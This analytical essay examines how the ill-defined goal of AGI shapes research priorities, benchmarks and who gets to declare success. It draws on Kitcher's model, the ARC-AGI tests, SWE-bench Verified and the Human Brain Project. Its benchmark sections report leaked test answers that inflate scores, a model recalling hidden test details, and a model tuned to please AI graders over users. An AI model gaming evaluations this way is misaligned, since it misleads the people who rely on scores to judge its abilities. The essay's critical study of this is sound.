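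Now suppose that the people on a successful approach share the credit equally. Under a 72–28 split, each person on A can expect 77.8 percent divided by 72, or about 1.08 percent of a prize, and each person on B can expect 30.1 percent divided by 28, which is also about 1.08 percent. Nobody gains by switching, so the split is stable. It gives the community a success rate of about 84.5 percent, almost as high as the best possible split. (Kitcher's shortcut, which divides people in proportion to each method's full potential, would give 67 to 33. It is accurate only if both methods have nearly as many people as they can use, and B doesn't.)

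Kitcher did not model rewards that arrive before anyone succeeds, so what follows is an inference from the model. Suppose everyone on A also collects a steady reward for visible progress, such as papers reporting higher test scores, while B is still too immature to produce any. If the steady reward is worth half the prize share that people could expect under the 72–28 split, people leave B until the split is 87 to 13. If it is worth a tenth more than that share, it is sensible for everyone to leave B, but the community is then back at 79 percent, with no alternative if A fails.

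There is some evidence that AI researchers face incentives like these. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based partly on interviews, argues that when journals and conferences reward the best benchmark score, the safest career move is to slightly improve the leading method. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) cites economic models that suggest similar incentives, including one in which firms race for the discoveries that pay soonest and neglect research with larger benefits later.

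An ill-defined goal probably makes this worse. Kitcher assumed that everyone can recognize a correct answer, so a chemist who chooses the unpopular method knows she will get the prize if it works. People may not agree on whether AGI has been achieved. A researcher whose unpopular approach succeeds by one definition might get no credit from people who use another, so higher scores are a more dependable way to earn credit. This is also an inference, and nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is.

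In the model, putting everyone on one approach is sometimes better than spreading people out. Kitcher also tried a curve that rises slowly at first and speeds up once an approach has a critical mass of people. On that curve, if even the better approach would need the whole workforce to reach its full potential, the community should put everyone on it. Companies that train the largest AI models could say they are in this position, with computing power in place of people. On the same curve, a community can also get stuck on one approach when it ought to divide, because a single person who switches achieves almost nothing. Kitcher thought laboratory directors could help by moving their whole group at once.

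### How much AI research has narrowed

Koch and Peterson estimated how often researchers published on different machine learning methods between 1993 and 2018. Until about 2012, several families of methods were popular in turn: decision trees, Bayesian networks (which represent probabilities as a graph), support vector machines (which separate data into classes) and neural networks. In 2013, the number of publications on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began to grow very rapidly. Publications on the other methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture".

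Klinger and colleagues measured topics instead of methods and found a less dramatic change. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints (papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review) dated 1986 to August 2020, and used software to sort the papers' vocabulary into several hundred topics. Two of their three measures of diversity take into account how evenly papers are spread over the topics, and both rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. The third depends only on how different the topics are from one another, and it leveled off earlier in most versions.

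So AI papers covered more subjects during the same years that deep learning crowded out other methods. Deep learning had proved useful for many things, including vision, language and medical scans. The later plateau was not a decline, so it is weaker evidence of narrowing than the paper's title might suggest.

The paper also found that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than other AI research. Companies published relatively more on recommendation systems, advertising and hardware for deep learning, while academics published relatively more on health, ethics and law. But after accounting for how much each of 188 organizations had published, the gap in range was statistically significant in only 5 of 18 versions of the analysis. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the organizations with the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft.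 This suggests that profit doesn't fully explain the narrowness, although these universities also work closely with industry.

Newer evidence covers all of computer science. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 2.5 million full papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much the words and technical terms overlapped in pairs of papers from the same year and discipline. The average overlap barely changed in physics and mathematics, but in computer science it rose almost in a straight line throughout the decade, a little more slowly after 2021. They attribute this rise to researchers concentrating on deep learning and, more recently, generative AI.

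This long, steady trend doesn't show that AI research itself became narrower. If AI papers make up a growing share of computer science, two computer science papers picked at random will look more alike even if AI is as varied as ever. More uniform formatting may also account for a little of the trend, since the share of computer science papers that follow one common five-section order rose from 25 to 55 percent. In biomedicine, most of a similar apparent trend disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard phrases about licensing and authors' contributions.

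Together, the studies give good evidence that researchers concentrated on one family of methods, and mixed evidence on whether they chose a narrower range of subjects. None of them tests whether the goal of AGI caused either pattern.

History gives some reason to doubt that the goal of general intelligence directs AI research. Deep learning took off in 2013, five years before OpenAI published its charter. According to Koch and Peterson, the field was most varied when its goal was vaguest. From the 1950s to the 1980s, the US government gave AI researchers large grants with little oversight, and they split into rival camps with different theories of thinking machines. The camps had no agreed way to settle their disputes, and funders eventually lost patience. In the late 1980s the Pentagon's research agency began to judge projects by their accuracy on fixed tasks, so researchers no longer had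 to agree on what intelligence was.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend both specific goals and a variety of approaches, but in Koch and Peterson's account, specific goals with a single score prepared the way for the monoculture. Several methods still competed on such tasks for about 25 years, because each was reasonably accurate with the data and computers of the time. The field narrowed when one method began to improve reliably with more data and computing power, which large companies had plenty of. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, and the US government spent a little over $6 billion.

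Research can therefore stay varied whether its goal is vague or specific. Variety seems to fall most when everyone competes on the same score and spending more on one approach raises that score more reliably than spending on the others. An anonymous scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance, because it guarantees some improvement while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. This guaranteed improvement is similar to the steady reward in the example with A and B.

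### What researchers said in 2025

In the largest recent survey on the question, most researchers did not put AGI first. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the survey in March 2025, in a report by a panel of 24 researchers, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Of the 475 responses, 67 percent came from academics and 19 percent from people in companies. About a fifth of respondents were students. Just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

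According to a forum post by van der Weij, 77 percent of survey respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23 percent preferred the reverse. The two options overlap, since many people at the companies pursuing AGI would say they want an acceptable balance too. A respondent could also think AGI is a fine goal and still rank it second.

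In the same survey, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticized the vast investment in scaling, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. The results of 2026 can't show whether they were right, because respondents didn't have to agree on a definition of AGI and developers have since changed their methods as well as the scale of their systems.

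If most researchers don't rank AGI first, as the survey suggests, and the field still concentrates on very large general models, the goal probably influences research more through the companies that pay for computing power than through researchers' convictions. The survey provides little evidence about those companies, since fewer than one in five respondents worked in industry.

### Whether the pursuit of generality paid off

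Supporters of pursuing general intelligence can reply that the pursuit has worked. Most of the criticism dates from 2025 or earlier, and AI has since done things that few people expected so soon. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. An outside committee accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but objected that the earlier human work behind it had not been properly credited.

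The biology result is perhaps a better example of generality. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on these designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets, and about 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Specialized biology models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates, but researchers had normally used specialized systems for the design work itself, much as they had used AlphaFold to predict protein shapes.

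Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' recommendations face a serious objection. A field that had followed them from the start would probably have funded better theorem provers and better protein models, each with its own goal and its own experts, but it might never have trained one model good at both. No one spends billions of dollars on a model with no particular task unless they want generality for its own sake, or at least expect it to be profitable. Koch and Peterson go further and argue that AI's fastest progress came largely because the field gave up its variety and autonomy.

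The critics can answer that they called AGI a poor basis for deciding what to build and for whom, and never predicted that large models would fail. A proof in algebra doesn't settle their complaint, but it does weaken one practical version of it. If general models keep outdoing specialized ones, then putting off the choice of a task is often good engineering, and taking on "generality debt" is sometimes justified.

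It is harder to say what deserves the credit, but there is a strong case for computing power. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the boom by winning a well-known image recognition contest in 2012, had nearly the same design as one from 1989, according to Koch and Peterson. It was much larger, with 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000, because its builders could train it on graphics chips made for video games. The chip designers weren't pursuing AGI. But cheaper computing would have improved specialized systems too, so it doesn't fully explain why developers built general ones.

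Commercial demand explains part of that choice. A company pays once to train a general model and can sell it to customers in every industry. Demand seems less important in the early years, when much of the companies' research went into products such as advertising and recommendations. Even so, two of the steps that made general models possible came from Google, whose main business was advertising, and neither required anyone to have AGI in mind. In 2013 Google researchers showed that a network could learn useful things by predicting words in ordinary text, which needs no human labeling. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind most later language models.

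The successes appeared where they did because the results are easy to check. A computer can check a formal proof, and a laboratory can test whether a protein binds. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, and outsiders can recognize a success. Mathematicians had stated these problems precisely decades before anyone asked a language model to solve them. So although the companies that built the models had an ill-defined goal, the results that impress people most are well-specified milestones that others had set.

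The vague goal probably mattered most as a motive. Google had invented the Transformer and had far more money than OpenAI, but OpenAI committed earlier and more heavily to making one language model larger and more general. Its stated aim of building AGI is a plausible reason, though being a newer company with no search business to protect might alone have made it bolder. DeepMind had the same aim but spent much of the 2010s on systems that play games, so wanting AGI did not determine which route a lab took.

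Success also does not show that concentrating so heavily on one approach was wise. In the example with A and B, approach A succeeds 79.5 percent of the time when everyone works on it and 77.8 percent when 28 people work on something else. Someone who sees only that A succeeded therefore learns almost nothing about which policy the community should have followed. The work of those 28 people matters when A fails, or when B would have reached the goal more cheaply or safely, but nobody can observe those cases after A has succeeded.

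The history of deep learning is the best argument for keeping a few people on B. Neural networks were out of favor for much of the period from the late 1960s to 2012, but a small group of researchers kept working on them. Kitcher's example is continental drift, which a few geologists kept defending in the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to have ruled it out. If AI researchers had always worked on whatever was raising scores fastest, deep learning might not have existed for so many of them to take up in 2013.

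## How benchmarks stand in for general intelligence

In the example with approaches A and B, rising test scores gave researchers a reason to crowd onto A. AI researchers use such scores as a proxy for general intelligence, and the substitution usually happens in five steps:

1. Researchers want to improve a quality that they can't measure.
2. Someone writes a test that seems to require it.
3. Conferences, investors and customers begin to reward high scores.
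4. Developers do whatever raises the score.
5. The best systems score close to the maximum, so the test can't tell them apart, and someone writes a harder one.

A rising benchmark score is evidence of progress only if the test tracks the quality it is meant to measure, and it can fail to do so in three ways. The test may never have measured that quality, as when people took strong chess play for a sign of general intelligence. Developers may optimize for the score until it no longer reflects the quality. Or the questions and answers may leak into the training data, so that a system can recall answers it is supposed to work out.

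The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Optimizing for a benchmark can have the same effect, known as Goodhart's law, even without any cheating. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its general ability and a knack for the particular test, and that the two vary independently along bell curves. If they vary equally among the models that developers try, and a model beats the average by 10 points, about 5 of those points probably come from ability. On a new test of the same ability, it would lead by only about 5. If developers find easy ways to improve the knack, so that it varies three times as much as ability does, only about 1 of the 10 points comes from ability.

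### What 445 benchmarks measured

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well language-model benchmarks measure what their designers say they measure. The team searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for language-model benchmarks, then used a small language model to discard papers that didn't qualify. Twenty-nine experts screened the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer recorded the quality the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and its designers' claims.

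Most of the papers (78 percent) defined the quality they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested qualities, such as "harmlessness". So only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition most experts would accept. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only about half offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so many reported differences between models could be due to chance.

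These figures are approximate. When two reviewers judged the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should precisely define the quality they want to measure, test only that quality, choose a representative sample of tasks, and disclose the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check for leaked material and keep some questions secret, report statistical uncertainty, study models' errors, and explain why the test is a valid measure.

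The advice about sampling is important. Some benchmarks borrow questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on them and still fail on larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues applied their checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. They judged it a generally valid test of grade-school math, although leaked questions had probably raised scores over time, since models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. They were less comfortable treating it as a test of logical reasoning. Good evidence for a narrow claim can therefore be weak evidence for a broader one, especially one as broad as general intelligence.

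### The ARC-AGI tests

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and built a test to fit that definition. On this view, skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. If two people reach the same level at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first learned far more efficiently. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn whatever people can learn, just as efficiently.

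*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest version, also describes the two earlier ones. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry, so memorizing old puzzles shouldn't help. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, reached 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times the computing power. It had trained on the test's public examples, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

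The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the grids but uses rules with several steps, which take people about five minutes to work out instead of 30 seconds. The designers also wanted puzzles that a program couldn't solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). On this test, o3 scored 3 percent.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the aim and plan a way to reach it. The score for each level compares the player's number of moves, *a*, with the number that a fairly typical successful person needed on a first try, *h*:

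$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. A cap limits the credit for beating the person. Later levels count for more, so a model that matches the person on the first of five levels and then gets stuck earns 1/15 of the points, or 6.7 percent. When the test came out, the leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. They were failing most of the easy opening levels or wasting many moves on them.

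| Date | System | Test | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | Standard | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | Standard | 37.6% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard | 0.5% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard | 62.7% |
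| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | Adapted | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | Adapted | 100% |

All of these scores come from the foundation. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the May 2026 result. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the foundation's November results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize.

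Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* reports that the average person scored 66 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

### What the setup changed

The two setups differ in what a model retains. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI built for its own products.

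OpenAI had pressed for something like this after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. It argued in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning, which made it hard for the model to learn during a game. The foundation replied that a uniform setup kept comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, the foundation had decided to report both.

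Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapted setup with reasoning turned off, compared with 62.7 percent in the standard setup at maximum effort. The best adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

The most widely shared scores were 99.9 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that these scores came from different setups. In the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, still an eightfold rise in two months.

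The choice of setup can change which company is ahead. The foundation's results page lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent. But according to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. Mowshowitz reported the Fable result in another November post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

ARC-AGI-3 has an exact scoring formula, but the formula does not settle what the test measures. The adapted setup is probably fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people remember what they were thinking a move earlier, and OpenAI's features are general ones that it did not write for these games. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies. But the foundation had said in its paper on ARC-AGI-3 that official scores would involve no such software, and it added the adapted setup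 only after companies had begun to compete on the test.

### Practice, leakage and learning

The foundation believes that developers have made ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 less reliable as tests, on purpose or by accident. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colors as numbers, and the foundation's instructions didn't specify which number stood for which color. The model still used the correct colors in its written reasoning, so it had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training.

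A developer can prepare a model for Chollet's test without showing it the secret questions. The developer can ask a model to invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The model ends up with so much practice that it has little left to learn when it is given a new puzzle. This is a more serious problem for Chollet's test than for most, because the test is supposed to measure how little practice a system needs. On an algebra test it would be a mild problem, since a student who has practiced a lot of algebra does know algebra.

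The ARC Prize Foundation designed the secret games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones. The foundation says it also requires companies not to retain the secret games and plans a new version roughly every year. These measures protect against leakage better than against practice. The score counts moves within a game and ignores everything the model did before it, so a model that had practiced on a million similar games would look like a fast learner. The foundation tries not to report systems specially prepared for the test, but it can't inspect the developers' training data.

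Even if practice played no part, a perfect score would not show that a model is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and most real work has neither. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not show AGI. In September it repeated that saturating the test is not "proof of achieving AGI" and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. OpenAI stated in its launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and its president told reporters that the company had reached AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

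How the foundation picks its tasks also limits what a high score can show. It looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A low score on such tasks is good evidence that a model lacks something most people have, but a high score shows only that developers have closed that particular gap, and there may be others that nobody has thought to test.

### A percentage for AGI

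*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to cover everything at once. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it borrows a list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of research on human test scores. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

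| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

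GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with more than half of the gain in mathematics, reasoning and writing, and none in storing memories. This breakdown is useful because it shows developers which abilities are missing. The total is harder to interpret because the method doesn't make every point equally hard to gain. The rise from 27 to 57 in two years therefore doesn't imply that the remaining 43 points would take about three more years.

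Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on storing memories gains 9 points for its speed and loses only 10 for being unable to remember anything new. A system with full marks in the other nine abilities would score 90 percent overall without being able to learn anything that lasted. The system that did every desk job but could not learn a new card game could score close to that. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for 100 percent, but people are bound to quote lower scores too.

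Another way to average is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, so that strength in one ability can't make up for the total absence of another. By that method GPT-5 gets 0 percent, because it scores zero on storing memories. A single point there would raise its overall score to about 49 percent, so this method is too sensitive to be much use either. The definition doesn't settle how far one ability can compensate for another, so a designer has to decide.

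Equal weights cause fewer problems with people because someone who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others, and hardly anyone who excels at mathematics is unable to form memories. AI developers, however, can improve one ability and leave another at zero. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using psychologists' statistical definition of it, which is based on how human test scores vary together.

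### A coding test that wore out

Proxies also fail when people agree about the goal, but those failures are much easier to detect. SWE-bench (2023) gives a model real bug reports from 12 open-source projects to fix, and checks the fixes with hidden automatic tests. Some of these tests were faulty, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and keep 500 good ones. It published them as a more reliable version in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), and developers soon began to report scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

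Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59 percent of them, mostly because the hidden tests required details that weren't in the bug report. One test failed any solution that didn't create a function with a particular name.

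That is about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If none of them could be solved honestly, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84 percent, or less if the unaudited problems also had faults. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent, so little room remained for real improvement.

The solutions had also leaked. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem in at least some cases. An OpenAI model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model referred to a feature that the hidden test required but the problem didn't mention. Faulty tests had lowered models' scores and leaks had raised them, so nobody could tell from the score how good a model was at fixing software. Epoch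 AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro, until something better came along. In June 2026, the coding company Cognition released another alternative, FrontierCode, which sets a more realistic standard by asking whether the person who maintains a software project would accept the model's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Code can pass every test and still be too messy for any maintainer to accept. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a checklist that maintainers wrote, which covers style and the project's conventions as well as whether the code works.

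Cognition released a harder version in October. In November, the best score in Anthropic's comparison of leading models, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, was 49.1 percent. The new test is closer to what customers want, but it depends more on opinion, because maintainers can disagree about style but not about whether a program crashes. A checklist also gives developers something new to optimize for. Mowshowitz complained that GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly but the user might not want.

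OpenAI could show that SWE-bench Verified was broken because engineers largely agree on what a correct fix is. Six engineers could review a problem and conclude that the test had rejected a correct answer. A similar panel could not decide whether an ARC score overstated a model's general intelligence, because its members would have no agreed definition to apply.

### Whether new tests refine the idea

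Chollet and others who design such tests can reply that scientists usually deal with vague ideas this way. People built and improved thermometers for more than two centuries before physicists had a good theory of temperature. On this view, each time an AI benchmark stops being useful, researchers have learned something about what intelligence involves, which helps them design a better one.

The ARC series gives this reply some support. Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed the same since 2019 while the tests have changed, so it would be unfair to accuse the foundation of redefining intelligence whenever a model did well. The first test, ARC-AGI-1, also detected a difference between models that other benchmarks missed. Between 2019 and 2024, language models improved rapidly on most benchmarks as they grew, but made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose sharply only when developers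 built models that reason before they answer, and those models turned out to be much more useful for programming and mathematics.

But the makers of thermometers could check one instrument against another using fixed points, such as the freezing point of water. The nearest thing in AI is human performance, and the foundation is right to measure it. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 people to produce the 135 in ARC-AGI-3. Human performance shows what a score on those games means, but it is little help in deciding which other games belong in the test.

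Models are also beating each new test sooner. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 15 months, since the best model had reached 89 percent by June 2026. ARC-AGI-3 lasted six months in the adapted setup. If a test takes longer to design than to beat, researchers will spend much of their time without a useful one.

Chollet has proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a more honest criterion than a score, but independent judges could never be sure it had been met, because someone might think of a new task the next day. The result also depends on how hard the task designers try.

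Beating ARC-AGI-3 was a well-specified milestone. The foundation said in advance that a model would have to match human efficiency on games it had never seen, and Astra did so in the adapted setup, using fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96 percent of levels. But a series of such milestones doesn't define the goal unless someone says which one will be the last.

For the next version of its test, the foundation is considering how to measure whether AI can improve itself repeatedly and whether it can innovate without a set problem. Both abilities are important, especially for safety, but most people can't do either easily. A test that measured them would no longer focus on what ordinary people can do and AI can't, and a model could fail it while meeting the foundation's own definition of AGI.

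## Who decides that the goal has been reached

The people who run most large programs also help decide whether those programs have succeeded, and an unclear goal lets them choose the standard after they have seen the results. The ARC Prize Foundation, by contrast, doesn't build or sell the models it tests.

Choosing the standard of success afterwards can be a large advantage. Suppose there are four plausible standards, and a program has an independent 30 percent chance of meeting each one. Managers who have to name their standard in advance succeed 30 percent of the time, while those who can choose afterwards have at least one success to report 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Critics who can also choose afterwards find at least one failure 99 percent of the time. Both sides can announce the verdict they wanted in about three programs out of four. Real standards overlap, so the true figures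 are lower, but funders still can't hold managers to account unless someone else compares the results with the original promise.

### From a simulated brain to a data service

In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told a TED conference in Oxford that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. He already ran the Blue Brain Project, which simulated small pieces of rat brain. In January 2013 the European Commission picked his much larger Human Brain Project as one of two winners from six finalists for its new "flagship" program. Each winner could expect about €1 billion over ten years, roughly half from the EU and the rest from national governments and participating institutions.

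Markram and his partners were more cautious in their formal plans. They proposed computing platforms for storing brain data, building models and running simulations, and said the platforms would eventually make it possible to simulate the whole human brain. Similarly, the cancer campaign's publicity promised a cure by 1976, but the law set no date.

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, which eventually gathered about 800 signatures. They thought the project was too narrow in its approach and likely to miss its goals. They were also angry about a plan to drop much of the cognition research from the project's core. They asked for an independent review and threatened to boycott the project's grants if the Commission refused.

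The project appointed a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed the Jülich research center in Germany, one of the project's partners. Even so, his committee largely agreed with the critics when it reported in March 2015. It found that the project's directors and the Commission had publicly raised unrealistic expectations, including a simulation of the entire human brain within the project's lifetime, and that this had damaged the project's scientific credibility. It recommended restoring cognitive research, concentrating on tools that other scientists could use, and reforming how the project was run. The board abolished the three-person executive committee through which Markram had helped lead the project.

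Later that year Markram and his colleagues published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

By the end of the project, its official objective no longer mentioned a simulated human brain. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone et al., 2024), an evaluation for the Commission by five outside scientists, describes the specific objective as a shared computing infrastructure to help neuroscientists collect, analyze, share and model brain data.

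Judged by that objective, the project did well. When the project ended in 2023, its infrastructure, EBRAINS, had about 8,500 returning users at nearly 1,500 institutions. The project set itself 15 performance indicators and exceeded nine of them, particularly those that counted the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing data and models to it. The panel's summary doesn't specify whether the project met or missed the other six. More than 500 researchers at 155 institutions produced over 3,000 publications for €607 million in EU funding, or about €200,000 per publication, not counting money from other sources.

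The change of aims was arguably a sensible correction. Outside scientists demanded it openly and a mediation committee recommended it. Nobody knew enough about the brain to simulate all of it, so if the Commission had held the project to a speech from 2009, it would probably have spent eight more years paying for a failure. The project did produce useful things, including what the panel considers one of the most complete digital atlases of the human brain. Doctors are also testing its models of individual patients' brains in a clinical trial for epilepsy.

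But one can also say that the project replaced its original goal and succeeded at the new one. It won the competition in 2013 partly because of an extraordinary promise, and the four losing finalists never got to compete against a proposal for a data service. Other people might have built that service better or for less money. The indicators also measure something far from the original aim, since an institution counts as a user of EBRAINS whether or not its scientists learn anything important there.

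The Commission was right to let the project change course, but the nine indicators aren't evidence that the original plan succeeded. In 2015 the Commission could have declared the simulation a failure, or at least abandoned, and then invited competing bids to build the infrastructure. It had reason to avoid this, because it had chosen the project and, according to the mediators, helped to oversell it. It also commissioned the later assessment. The panel members wrote that the views were their own, and they had good reason to judge the project by its revised aim. But a government can't use their assessment to decide whether to fund the next scientist who promises to simulate a brain.

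The vague goal made the substitution easier. The panel lists "advanced brain simulation platforms across scales" among the project's achievements, which sounds close to what Markram had promised. If he had specified in 2009 what the simulation had to do and how much biological detail it had to include, nobody could have mistaken the platforms for the promised simulation.

### What the word AGI was worth to Microsoft

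For several years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive versions of the terms. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when that had happened, so OpenAI could cancel Microsoft's most valuable rights by declaring success.

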